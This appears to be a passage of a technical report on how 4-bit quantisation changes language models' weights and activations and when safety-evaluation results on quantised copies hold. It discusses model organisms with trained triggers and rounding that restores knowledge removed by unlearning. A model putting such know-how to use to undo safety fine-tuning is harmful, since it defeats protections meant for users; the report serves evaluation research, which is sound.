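# 4-bit quantisation in safety evaluations: effects on activations and behaviour, and when the results can be trusted

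## Number formats, quantisation and the terms of safety evaluation

Quantisation means storing a neural network's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits by rounding each number to one of a small set of values. People who run large language models on their own machines use it mainly to save memory. A language model consists mostly of large matrices of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Weights are usually stored in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion of them takes about 140 GB, more than an 80 GB data-centre card holds. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model takes about 39 GB and fits on one 48 GB card.

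Safety researchers face the same memory limits. Someone who wants to know whether a 70-billion-parameter model refuses harmful requests often has one GPU rather than four, so they test a 4-bit copy, and the result can easily be published under the original model's name. It is hard to say how often this happens, because a paper that omits the precision doesn't show whether the model was quantised. Some papers do report it. For example, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025), which studies models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, states the library, the 4-bit format and the arithmetic format used.

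A 4-bit copy has different weights from the original, so it is strictly a different model, and whether the difference matters depends on what the test is for. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, which are small enough to run at 16 bits beside their 4-bit copies, but people most need quantisation for larger models.

In this report, a "build" is one specific copy of a model, defined by its checkpoint (the file of trained weights), its number format and its quantiser (the rounding procedure). "Full precision" means the 16-bit checkpoint from which a quantised build was made, though elsewhere it often means 32-bit arithmetic.

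### Formats from 32 bits down to 4

A floating-point number has three fields: a sign bit, an exponent that sets the power of two, and a mantissa that sets the position between that power of two and the next. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer spacing. The spacing doubles at each power of two, so small numbers are closer together than large ones.

| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | Largest finite value | Gap just above 1 |
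|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

BF16 is the upper half of an FP32 number, as Vasilev explains in *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats. It keeps FP32's range but has less precision. A weight of 1.003 becomes exactly 1 in BF16 and about 1.0029 in FP16, which is eight times more precise but overflows above 65,504. Converting a checkpoint between the two formats can therefore change some numbers, though by far less than converting it to a 4-bit format does.

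FP8 has two common variants, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. Implementations of the same variant can handle out-of-range values differently. Given the input 1000, some E4M3 implementations store 448, the largest value the format can represent, and others store "not a number". Vasilev notes that the open standard permits both.

INT8 and INT4 have no exponent. INT8 can represent 256 evenly spaced whole numbers, and INT4 can represent 16. A separate number, the scale, sets the value of one unit.

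Every 4-bit format has 16 codes, but the values those codes represent differ between formats. INT4 usually runs from −8 to 7. FP4 has 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with their negatives. NF4 (NormalFloat), which Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues introduced in *QLoRA* (2023), has 16 fixed values from −1 to 1. The values are about 0.08 to 0.09 apart next to zero, where most weights are, and about 0.3 apart at the ends.

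Ranges this narrow do not fit a whole weight matrix, so quantisers divide the matrix into groups, also called blocks, and store a scale with each. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) defines a block as one shared scale and k small elements, with each number equal to the scale times its element. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use FP4 elements. In MXFP4, 32 elements share an 8-bit scale that can only be a power of two. According to *Cruella* (2026), a chip-design paper, hardware can apply that scale by adding exponents, whereas INT4 groups take any floating-point scale and need a multiplication. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, each with an E4M3 scale, which allows fractions, and adds one FP32 scale for the whole matrix. According to NVIDIA's technical report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), MXFP4's power-of-two scales can make a block's largest number so small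 that the top FP4 values, ±4 and ±6, go unused.

A "4-bit" model needs more than 4 bits per weight because the scales also take up memory. *MXCode* (2026) gives the bits per weight as the element bits plus the scale bits divided by the block size. That is 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits for MXFP4 and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits for NVFP4, leaving out NVFP4's matrix-level scale. NF4 with a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights also needs 4.5 bits. Dettmers and colleagues reduce this to about 4.13 bits by rounding the scales to 8 bits, which they call double quantisation.

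### Rounding one group of weights

The simplest quantiser is round-to-nearest. For a group of weights w and a width of b bits, it computes

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

q = round(w / s)

ŵ = s · q

s is the step size, the distance between neighbouring values the quantiser can represent; q is the integer stored in the file; and ŵ is the weight the model uses after quantisation. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, give this formula for activations, with an optional clipping factor, and the same arithmetic applies to weights. At 4 bits the divisor is 7.

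A group of four weights might be 0.070, 0.021, −0.013 and 0.004, though real groups are larger, commonly 16 to 128 weights. The largest is 0.070, so the step is 0.01. Dividing each weight by the step gives 7, 2.1, −1.3 and 0.4, which round to 7, 2, −1 and 0, so the model ends up with 0.07, 0.02, −0.01 and 0.00. The rounding errors (quantised value minus original) are 0, −0.001, +0.003 and −0.004. No error can exceed half a step, but the errors are very uneven relative to the size of the weights, since the largest weight is unchanged and the smallest becomes zero.

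The largest weight in a group sets the step for the whole group. If it were 0.140, the step would be 0.02 and −0.013 would be rounded to −0.02. Small groups limit how many weights one large weight can affect. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation that the rounding error is spread evenly over one step, s, and has variance s²/12. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance by a factor of about four.

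The same four weights come out differently in the other 4-bit formats. (For NVFP4 the figures assume that the format can store the ideal scale exactly.)

| Original | INT4 | NF4 | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.070 | 0.0700 | 0.0700 | 0.0625 | 0.0700 |
| 0.021 | 0.0200 | 0.0237 | 0.0234 | 0.0233 |
| −0.013 | −0.0100 | −0.0129 | −0.0156 | −0.0117 |
| 0.004 | 0.0000 | 0.0056 | 0.0078 | 0.0058 |

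INT4 rounds the smallest weight to zero, and MXFP4 nearly doubles it. Four numbers are too few to rank the formats, but they show that the phrase "a 4-bit copy" leaves much unspecified. Even "INT4, round-to-nearest" is ambiguous. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides by 8 where the formula above divides by 7, which makes the step 0.00875 and turns 0.021 into 0.0175.

### How the common quantisers choose values

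Round-to-nearest treats every weight separately. What matters to the model is the output of a whole layer, and some quantisers aim at that directly.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds weights using a small set of sample texts, the calibration set. For a layer's weight matrix W, it looks for the rounded matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖WX − ŴX‖², where X holds the layer's inputs on those texts. The algorithm rounds one column, then adjusts the columns not yet rounded to cancel as much of the error as possible. A weight may therefore not end up at the value nearest its original one. The method took about four GPU-hours on a model with 175 billion parameters.

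AWQ uses sample text only to measure which input channels carry large activations. It multiplies the weights of those channels by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor. This scaling leaves the product unchanged and reduces the relative rounding error in those weights. Lin and colleagues found that activation size was a better guide than weight size to which channels to protect. Rounding OPT-6.7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to 3 bits raised its perplexity (how badly it predicts text) from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits reduced it to 11.39 when they chose the channels by activation size, but only to 22.37 when they chose them by weight size.

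The K-quants belong to llama.cpp, an inference engine (software that runs a model) popular on laptops and desktops. Its older Q4_0 format simply rounds weights in groups of 32. A K-quant such as Q4_K_M divides a super-block of 256 weights into smaller groups and usually quantises the groups' scales as well. The formats also keep selected parts of the model, such as embeddings, at higher precision, so the file is larger than the nominal bit width implies. Kurt lists Q3_K_S at about 3.44 bits per weight, but his 8-billion-parameter model shrank by 77.23% from 16 bits, which is about 3.6 bits per weight. Volunteers developed these formats in code and discussion threads, and *Llamas on the Web* (2026), a paper on running models in a browser, remarks that nobody explicitly laid out the design decisions.

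The Python library bitsandbytes quantises weights to NF4 without calibration. It divides each group of 64 weights by the group's largest absolute value and rounds each result to the nearest of the 16 fixed values. Two people who quantise the same checkpoint with the same settings should therefore get the same weights, whereas a GPTQ or AWQ build also depends on the sample text chosen for calibration. Dettmers and colleagues derived the 16 values from the quantiles of a normal distribution, which trained weights roughly follow, and called the result information-theoretically optimal. *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)* (2023) disputes this, arguing that the best values depend on the group size because the typical weight in a larger group is smaller relative to the maximum. This objection does not change the measured result that NF4 beat both FP4 and INT4. *Towards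 Green AI* (2026) describes the library's 8-bit mode as a different scheme that converts most weights to INT8 and keeps a few columns with very large values at 16 bits.

### Storage, arithmetic and activations

A format's name usually describes only storage. The bitsandbytes library keeps NF4 weights in memory as 4-bit codes and unpacks each matrix to 16 bits just before multiplying. The user sets the dtypes (number formats) for storage and computing separately. Dettmers and colleagues computed in BF16, and Singh and Sajjad in FP16. Unpacking takes time. *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* (2026), a study of speech models, ran one checkpoint in several formats on the same card and found that NF4 was slower than FP32, though it used less memory.

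NF4 builds of this kind are weight-only, or W4A16, meaning that weights are stored at 4 bits and activations at 16. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token (a word or piece of a word). In a W4A4 build both are at 4 bits, which lets recent hardware such as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply FP4 numbers directly. Weight errors are the same for every prompt, whereas activation errors change with the input and are hard to keep small because a few activation values, the outliers, are very large. Although llama.cpp counts as weight-only, Kurt notes that some of its routines briefly round activations to 8 bits inside a single operation.

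### Models trained with low precision in view

Everything described so far is post-training quantisation, which rounds the values in a finished model. Quantisation-aware training includes the rounding during training, so the weights can adapt to it.

Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, was released in 4-bit form. The model card on NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) page gives its native format as INT4, reached through quantisation-aware training after pretraining, and reports every benchmark score at INT4. The 4-bit build is therefore the original. A 16-bit file unpacked from it would hold the same rounded weights in more bytes, and rounding that file again to NF4 or a K-quant would produce a new build. The card calls the speed-up from INT4 lossless but gives no 16-bit scores for comparison, so that remains the developer's claim.

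A model trained with 4-bit arithmetic may still be released at higher precision. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pretrained on 10 trillion tokens using NVFP4 multiplications. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a matching model trained in FP8. But NVIDIA kept the main copy of the weights in FP32 and 16% of the linear layers in BF16, and ran the evaluations in BF16. The scores therefore show that 4-bit training can work, but not how the model would perform if it were also run at 4 bits.

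### Terms from safety evaluation

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines to do what the prompt asks. Evaluators usually report the share of prompts the model refuses, which should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They have to decide which replies count as refusals, either by matching phrases or by using a second model as a judge.

A trigger is an input feature, such as an odd string, that switches on a trained behaviour the model does not otherwise show. A model organism, named by analogy with the fruit flies used in genetics, is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a triggered behaviour, so that others can test whether a detection method finds it. If rounding weakens the flaw and a detector misses it in the 4-bit copy, the cause could be the rounding or the detector.

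One cheap way to train a flaw in is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The original matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices whose product adds a correction to it:

Y = XW + c · XL₁L₂

where X is the layer's input, Y its output and c a constant. For a matrix of 4096 by 4096, about 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 has some 131,000. What happens to the correction under quantisation depends on the order of steps. Dettmers and colleagues leave the adapter in BF16 beside an NF4 base, so the correction itself never passes through 4-bit rounding. *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* follows the other order: merge the fine-tuned weights into one model, then round the sum. Both procedures produce a "4-bit fine-tuned model", and the two can differ in exactly the part that a safety test is about.

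A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of a model from its activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum v · h + b from an activation vector h and uses the result to predict, for example, whether the model is making a false statement. The researcher fits v and b on the activations of one build of the model.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts running text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Papers on quantisers rely on it heavily, but Sathyanarayanan and Xu show that it can miss the loss of rare facts. In four models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters with 4-bit activations, perplexity rose by 6–16% at the best-tuned settings, while accuracy on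 questions answered from memory fell by 10–23%, and the lost facts were mostly rare ones. They did not test triggers, but a behaviour that appears only on one odd string contributes almost nothing to an average over ordinary text, so a small rise in perplexity is poor evidence that the behaviour has survived.

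## How rounding changes a model's activations

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Quantisation replaces W with W + E, where E holds the rounding errors, so the output becomes

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

After rounding, the layer computes what it did before plus an extra term, Ex, where E is the matrix of weight errors and x is the input. Each entry of Ex is a sum of weight errors, each multiplied by one input value. A weight error therefore affects the output in proportion to the size of the input value it multiplies.

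In the earlier example, INT4 rounded the weights 0.070, 0.021, −0.013 and 0.004 to 0.07, 0.02, −0.01 and 0. If all four inputs are 1, the exact output is 0.082 and the quantised output is 0.080. If the fourth input is 50, the exact output rises to 0.278 but the quantised output stays at 0.080, because rounding set its weight to zero.

In real models, much of the rounding error in a layer's output comes from the input channels with the largest activations. *DecDEC* (2024) restores the 16-bit weights one input channel at a time in 3-bit and 4-bit AWQ copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gap between the original output, Wx, and its quantised version closes quickly when the channels with the largest activations are restored first, and much more slowly when the order is random.

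Because Ex depends on x, one build can reduce performance on some tasks more than others. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) measure the ratio of signal to rounding error in a layer's output and split it, in decibels, into M + S − N. M compares the size of the weights with the size of their errors. S is the strength of the task's activations along the direction of the weights, and N is their strength along the direction of the errors. M is fixed for a given build, but S and N change with the text. In 3-bit builds, N accounted for much of the difference between encyclopaedia text, commonsense questions and arithmetic problems.

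Zhou and colleagues also benchmarked 76 weight-only configurations. At 4 bits, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters kept 87–99% of their above-chance performance. Smaller models did worse. With GPTQ, Qwen3 kept 71% at 0.6 billion parameters, 81% at 1.7 billion and 95% at 4 billion. If someone develops a safety test on a very small 4-bit model, quantisation has probably damaged that model more than it would a large one.

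### How the error travels through the layers

A transformer block adds an update to the vector it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. The error after a block is therefore the error already in its input plus the error in its update, which comes from applying rounded weights to an input that is already slightly wrong.

*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much an early rounding error can grow. Each later block multiplies the error by at most 1 + K, where K is the largest factor by which the block's update can stretch a difference in its input. With K = 0.1 and 60 blocks, the error could grow to about 300 times its original size.

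The measured growth in error is far smaller. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) reports an experiment on OPT-2.7B that quantises one layer and leaves the others at full precision. Large errors from early layers stayed at about the same relative size through the rest of the network.

One might put this down to the weights being close to their original values, but that can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to NVFP4 and did the same to a randomly initialised copy. The weights were about equally close to their originals in both, yet the final error was 5.5 times larger in the untrained model. If Δh is the error in the residual stream and Δu the error in a block's update, then

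‖Δhₗ‖² − ‖Δhₗ₋₁‖² = ‖Δuₗ‖² + 2⟨Δhₗ₋₁, Δuₗ⟩

In the trained model, the last term tends to be negative, meaning that the new error points partly against the inherited one. Over the first 48 of 64 blocks, this cancelled about half of the error that the updates added, compared with almost none in the untrained model. Chen and colleagues then rotated each new error in blocks 17–48 so that it no longer opposed the inherited one, without changing its size. This roughly tripled the final relative error.

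Enough rounding error remains to change what the model writes. Rounding turned the final vector by 12° on average. Accuracy over six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points, but the most likely next token changed at 8–13% of positions, depending on the text. Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss these changes. Tests in which the model writes freely are more sensitive to them, because a changed token becomes part of the input for every later token.

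Model size and quantisation method both affect how much error builds up. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models amplify inherited error less. Some quantisation methods are also designed to correct this error by feeding each layer the already quantised input and choosing weights that bring its output closer to the original network's (*When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, 2026).

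### Rounding the activation itself

A W4A4 build also rounds the activations to 4 bits, and a large value can then cause a different kind of error by making the smaller values round to zero. Suppose a token's activation has 4,096 values, one of them 70 and the rest close to 1 or −1. With a single scale for the whole token, the step is 70/7 = 10. Every value smaller than 5 in magnitude rounds to zero, so the next layer receives only the 70.

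The deadzone is the range within half a step of zero, where values round to zero. Here, 4,095 of the vector's 4,096 values fall in the deadzone, and rounding them to zero removes nearly half of the vector's energy (the sum of its squared values). Values outside the deadzone still have ordinary rounding error, which Sathyanarayanan and Xu call grid error.

A quantiser can shrink the step by clipping, which means setting the top of the range below the largest value. Halving the range in this example reduces the step to 5 and cuts the 70 to 35. The deadzone still extends to 2.5, so the small values round to zero anyway.

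A vector's crest factor, its largest value divided by its root-mean-square value, measures how spiky it is. In this example it is 70/1.48, or about 47. For a fixed number of bits, error relative to signal grows roughly with the square of the crest factor. The example is at the top of the range that Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, where the mean crest factors of layer inputs ran from 7.5 to 47. In every model, the spikiest input was the one to the down-projection, the last matrix in a block's feed-forward part. At 4 bits, 93–98% of that input's values rounded to zero, which removed 19–31% of its energy.

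*PhaseQuant* (2026) describes a related problem in the residual stream, where one very large update can make the rounding step so large that smaller values carrying information from earlier layers may be rounded away. Later layers cannot easily recover this information, because many different vectors round to the same codes. *ResCom* (2026) adds a small side branch that processes the rounding remainder, which quantisation would otherwise discard. On Llama-3-8B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 24% to 36%, which suggests that the remainders held useful information.

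### Spreading outliers by rotation

The common remedy is to rotate the vector before rounding it. A Hadamard matrix contains only +1 and −1, and its rows are perpendicular to one another. Divided by the square root of its width, it becomes a rotation H, which preserves the length of any vector. Since HᵀH is the identity,

Wx = (WHᵀ)(Hx)

In exact arithmetic the result is unchanged, but the quantiser now rounds Hx instead of x. In the example, the outlier adds or subtracts 70/64, or about 1.1, at every coordinate. The other values' combined contribution to each coordinate roughly follows a bell curve with a spread of 1. The largest coordinate is then likely to be between 4 and 5, giving a step of about 0.7, with only around 15% of the coordinates in the deadzone.

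After a full rotation, Sathyanarayanan and Xu found crest factors of 3.5–3.9 for every input, about the same as for random Gaussian vectors of those widths. The deadzone removed only 0.5% of the down-projection input's energy. *QuaRot* (2024), which introduced the method they used, folds Hadamard rotations into the weight matrices, so the rotation usually adds little run-time overhead. According to *PrefixQuant* (2024), a few rotations, including the one at the down-projection, cannot be folded in and have to run during inference.

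Rotation works less well when an outlier is very large. If the outlier were 1,000 instead of 70, it would add or subtract about 16 at every coordinate. The rotated values would form two separate clumps, and the rounding step would be nearly 3, so the small values would again be hard to recover. *SignRot* (2026) analyses this two-peaked pattern at the down-projection. Tokens with such massive activations also explain why Hadamard rotations beat random ones in W4A4 builds. Xiang (2024) found in *DFRot* that the two give similar errors on ordinary tokens but differ on these. Sathyanarayanan and Xu left the very large activation at the first position out of their crest factors, so their averages do not cover the hardest case.

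QuaRot's code can't build a Hadamard matrix for some layer widths, and 10 of 42 popular open models have at least one such width. The obvious workaround is to rotate the vector in smaller blocks, but this spreads an outlier only within its own block. In Qwen3-4B, it left one input with a crest factor of 7.0. A full-width matrix does exist for that input, and using it reduced the drop on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

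### Is rounding error just noise?

If rounding error were ordinary noise, its size would be all that anyone needed to know. The argument for this view expands the model's loss L (the quantity behind perplexity) around the original activation h:

L(h + ε) ≈ L(h) + g·ε + ½ εᵀAε

Here ε is the rounding error, g the gradient of the loss and A the matrix of its second derivatives. Suppose that the error is as likely to point along the gradient as against it, so that g·ε averages to zero. Suppose also that errors in different coordinates are unrelated, so that only the diagonal of A counts, and that the average squared gradient Fⱼ can stand in for that diagonal. Up to a constant factor, this leaves

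ΔL ≈ Σ Fⱼεⱼ²

The signs of the errors no longer matter, so any two errors with the same size in each coordinate should do the same harm. To trust perplexity on this basis, one also has to assume that harm to the loss on ordinary text tracks harm to everything else.

The deadzone conflicts with the premises about direction and independence. When a value hⱼ rounds to zero, its error is exactly −hⱼ, so the error always points against the signal and depends on it completely. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether this matters by replacing the real error with either Gaussian noise of matched power or errors of exactly the same sizes with randomised signs.

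| Test | Real error | Gaussian noise | Signs randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy kept, 4 bits, no rotation | 68% | 94% | 94% |
| Copying accuracy kept, 3 bits, no rotation | 0.1% | 68% | 70% |
| Facts lost by Llama-3.2-3B, 4 bits, rotated | 227 | 506 | 242 |
| Facts lost by Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits, rotated | 211 | 247 | 226 |

In the copying task, the model must repeat the token that followed the current one earlier in a random sequence. The percentages are medians over four models of up to about 2 billion parameters, with rounding at a single block. At 3 bits, the real rounding error destroys the ability to copy, while errors of identical size with shuffled signs leave most of it intact. Treating rounding error as random noise therefore fails at 3 bits, but it works at 6 and 8 bits, where quantised models had about the same perplexity as models with matched noise. Model size also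 matters. Qwen2.5-32B kept 98% of its copying accuracy at 3 bits and broke down only at 2 bits.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu then quantised the input to every linear layer and applied the parts of the error separately. In unrotated 6-bit models, deadzone error alone caused 54% of the damage to performance on a key-and-value retrieval task in Llama-3.2-3B and 125% in Qwen3-1.7B. Shares can exceed 100% because parts of an error can offset each other. Deadzone error also weakens the sparse-autoencoder features that interpretability researchers study (see the section on probes).

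Rotation makes the rounding error much more like random noise. In rotated 4-bit models, grid error alone caused 60–72% of the damage to copying, and deadzone error caused at most 28%. Gaussian noise reproduced 81–121% of the copying damage across five models. On retrieval, however, it reproduced only about 60% of the damage in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, so some harmful structure remains in the error after rotation.

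Stochastic rounding removes bias by rounding up or down at random so that the error averages to zero, but it roughly doubles the error's power. It did worse than ordinary rounding in all four models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu tried. *When Dynamic Scaling Fails* (2026) reports the same trade-off in models that carry a recurrent state from token to token. Once rotation has removed most of the structure, the size of the error seems to matter more than its bias.

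### What perplexity gets right and wrong

The remaining premise was that loss on ordinary text is a proxy for other kinds of damage. This loss ranks quantisers well. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared settings within each of four models, using questions the model had to answer from memory. In 33 of 34 pairs, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy. The random-token retrieval task ranked only 27 pairs correctly. Perplexity was also a good guide to how much to clip, and tuning the clipping halved the accuracy that Llama-3.2-3B lost on TriviaQA.

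Perplexity is a poor measure of how much is lost. Accuracy fell by 10–23% where perplexity rose by only 6–16%, and the gap can be wider still. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gaussian noise gave a perplexity of 8.94 and the real rounding error gave 8.84, but the noise removed more than twice as many facts. The real error with its signs randomised removed about as many facts as the original. This fits the formula reasonably well, since the loss depended on how the error's size was spread over the coordinates.

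At its best 4-bit setting, each model lost 139–164 correct answers and gained only 44–58, so the changes were not random reshuffling. Losses were more common on questions that few models could answer. Each model lost 43–51% of its correct answers to questions that none of the other three could answer. On questions that all the others could answer, three of the models lost 6–9%, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19%.

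Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether the model lost these rare facts simply because it had low confidence in them. In a regression that included the model's confidence in the right answer, each additional model that could recall a fact multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46. Confidence added little once the regression accounted for the number of other models that could recall the fact. That number is a crude measure of how firmly a model has stored a fact, but the pattern held in all four models.

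### What carries over to weight-only builds

Most safety researchers who quantise use weight-only builds, such as NF4 or GPTQ. These builds keep activations at 16 bits, so the token with one value of 70 enters the layer without its small values being rounded to zero or its large one being clipped. Its crest factor is therefore a poor guide to the damage to expect. The outlier matters only because it multiplies the errors in one column of weights.

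Weights also have a deadzone, as the example of 0.004 rounding to zero showed. Its effect is usually mild because quantisers give each small group of weights its own scale. If weights follow a normal distribution, the largest in a group of 64 is typically about 2.6 standard deviations from zero. INT4 then rounds about 15% of the weights to zero, and these carry about 0.2% of the energy. This is much closer to the rotated case than the unrotated one. Rotation can also help with weights, mainly at lower bit widths. According to the survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), QuIP# used rotation for weight-only quantisation of Llama 2 below 4 bits.

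Sathyanarayanan and Xu ran some weight-only builds, using GPTQ on rotated weights:

| Model | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit weights | Retrieval, 16-bit | Retrieval, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 8.11 | 0.495 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 | 9.68 | 0.442 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 | 8.09 | 0.510 | 0.464 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 | 8.94 | 0.380 | 0.359 |

After quantisation, perplexity rose by only 2–4%. Retrieval fell in three models but improved in the fourth, an unexplained result. The change in retrieval also depended on the quantiser. In Qwen3-8B-Base, AWQ lowered retrieval from 0.480 to 0.383, while GPTQ lowered it only to 0.477.

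The 10–23% loss of facts cannot be applied directly to builds with 4-bit weights alone, because no closed-book results were reported for them. However, adding 4-bit weights to a Llama-3.2-3B that already had 4-bit activations raised its TriviaQA loss from 5.9 to 13.3 percentage points, while perplexity rose only from 8.36 to 8.74. The TriviaQA loss grew less in the other models, by 0.9 points in Qwen3-4B, for example. Perplexity can therefore understate the damage from weight rounding, but these runs are not enough to estimate by how much.

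The noise controls are an even weaker guide because they replaced activation errors but left weight errors unchanged. In a weight-only build, the weight error E is the same matrix for every prompt, so if it weakens some behaviour, running more prompts will not average out the effect. The section on refusal describes matched perturbations of that behaviour.

Singh and Sajjad examined the first, middle and last blocks of their NF4 models. They found almost no change in the number of dead neurons, which stay at or near zero on every input in a dataset. In the first block of OPT-6.7B, the share of dead neurons was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The number of neurons that contribute strongly to a prediction changed much more, and not in a consistent direction. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B and rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2.

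## When rounding erases a narrow fine-tuned behaviour

Safety researchers often fine-tune a model to add or remove one specific behaviour. This training usually changes each weight by far less than the step size of a 4-bit format, so rounding the fine-tuned model might restore the original model. Rounding does come close to this after unlearning, but most of the evidence on trained triggers suggests that they survive rounding.

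### The step-size argument

In the earlier INT4 example, the step size was 0.01 and a weight of 0.021 rounded to 0.02. If fine-tuning raises that weight to 0.02102, it still rounds to 0.02 and the change is lost. An increase changes the rounded value only if it moves the weight past 0.025, the midpoint between 0.02 and 0.03.

If weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between two midpoints, an update of size δ moves a weight across a midpoint with probability δ/s, where s is the step size. For an update of 0.00002, 1 weight in 500 crosses. The other 499 have the same value in the quantised fine-tuned model as in the quantised original. At 8 bits, the step for the same group is 0.070/127, or about 0.00055, so about 1 weight in 28 changes.

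Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, use this argument to explain why 4-bit rounding can restore knowledge that a model had been trained to forget. They write that a weight change must exceed the step size to alter the rounded value. This condition is too strict, since a weight of 0.02499 needs to increase by only 0.00002 to round to 0.03 instead of 0.02.

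Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, compared the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after unlearning. Unlearning changed the weights by 0.00003 on average and left 83% of them unchanged. After 4-bit rounding, at least 99.94% of the weights were the same in both models, compared with about 99% after 8-bit rounding. However, their 4-bit step was very coarse because they set it from the range of the whole model, which gave 0.268, or from the range of a whole matrix. With a step of 0.01, as in the small group above, an average change of 0.00003 would change the rounded values of about 0.3% of weights.

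### What the argument leaves out

Counting the unchanged weights ignores how far the others move. A weight that crosses a midpoint jumps a full step, which in the example is 500 times the update. If Q is the rounding function, the average change is

E[Q(w + δ) − Q(w)] = (δ/s) · s = δ

Rounding therefore preserves the whole update on average. This is a derivation rather than an experimental finding, and it assumes that weights are spread evenly within their rounding intervals.

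Rounding makes the update much noisier. The root-mean-square difference between the two quantised models is √(sδ), or about 0.00045 per weight. This is 22 times the original update, even though almost all the weights are identical in the two quantised models.

Suppose a layer output adds up 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1, and fine-tuning lowers every weight by 0.00002. The output falls by 0.082. After 4-bit rounding, about 8 of the weights drop by 0.01 each, so the output is still about 0.08 lower than in the quantised original, give or take 0.03. But rounding all 4,096 weights also adds an error to the output, typically about 0.18 at 4 bits and 0.01 at 8 bits. The fine-tuning effect is therefore less than half the size of the rounding error at 4 bits and eight times its size at 8 bits. If the behaviour disappears at 4 bits, the likely cause is that the rounding error disrupts it.

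Mishra and Mehreen's 16-bit model fits this account. Neighbouring BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so storing the model in BF16 would round away most updates of 0.00002 or 0.00003. That is probably why 83% of the weights had not changed. The model still scored zero for reciting the text it had been trained to forget, so a behaviour can evidently survive losing most of its weight updates, provided the added error is small.

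Forgetting seems especially fragile. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions and plotted the loss. The loss on the data to be forgotten changed sharply, while the loss on the data to be retained was much flatter. They expand the loss as in the previous section, but around the weights instead of an activation, so the damage depends on the slope and curvature of the loss. Unlearning ends at a compromise between forgetting and retaining, so the forget loss still has a slope there. Its curvature is also high, and both make it sensitive to small errors in the weights.

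This may also explain why the old text comes back, rather than nonsense. The original knowledge may be stored robustly, with unlearning adding only a fragile suppression on top of it. One could test this by adding random errors, of the same size as the rounding errors, to the full-precision unlearned model. If the text returned, fragility alone could explain the failure.

### Unlearning undone by 4-bit rounding

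Machine unlearning trains a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data (the forget set) while preserving its performance on other data (the retain set). Unlearning is the best-measured case of quantisation reversing a narrow change.

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, both from the MUSE benchmark. Three methods used gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly. The other three used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the forget set less likely than it was under the original model. In each group, one method did nothing to protect the retain set, one also trained on the retain set, and one penalised changes in the model's predictions on it (a KL penalty).

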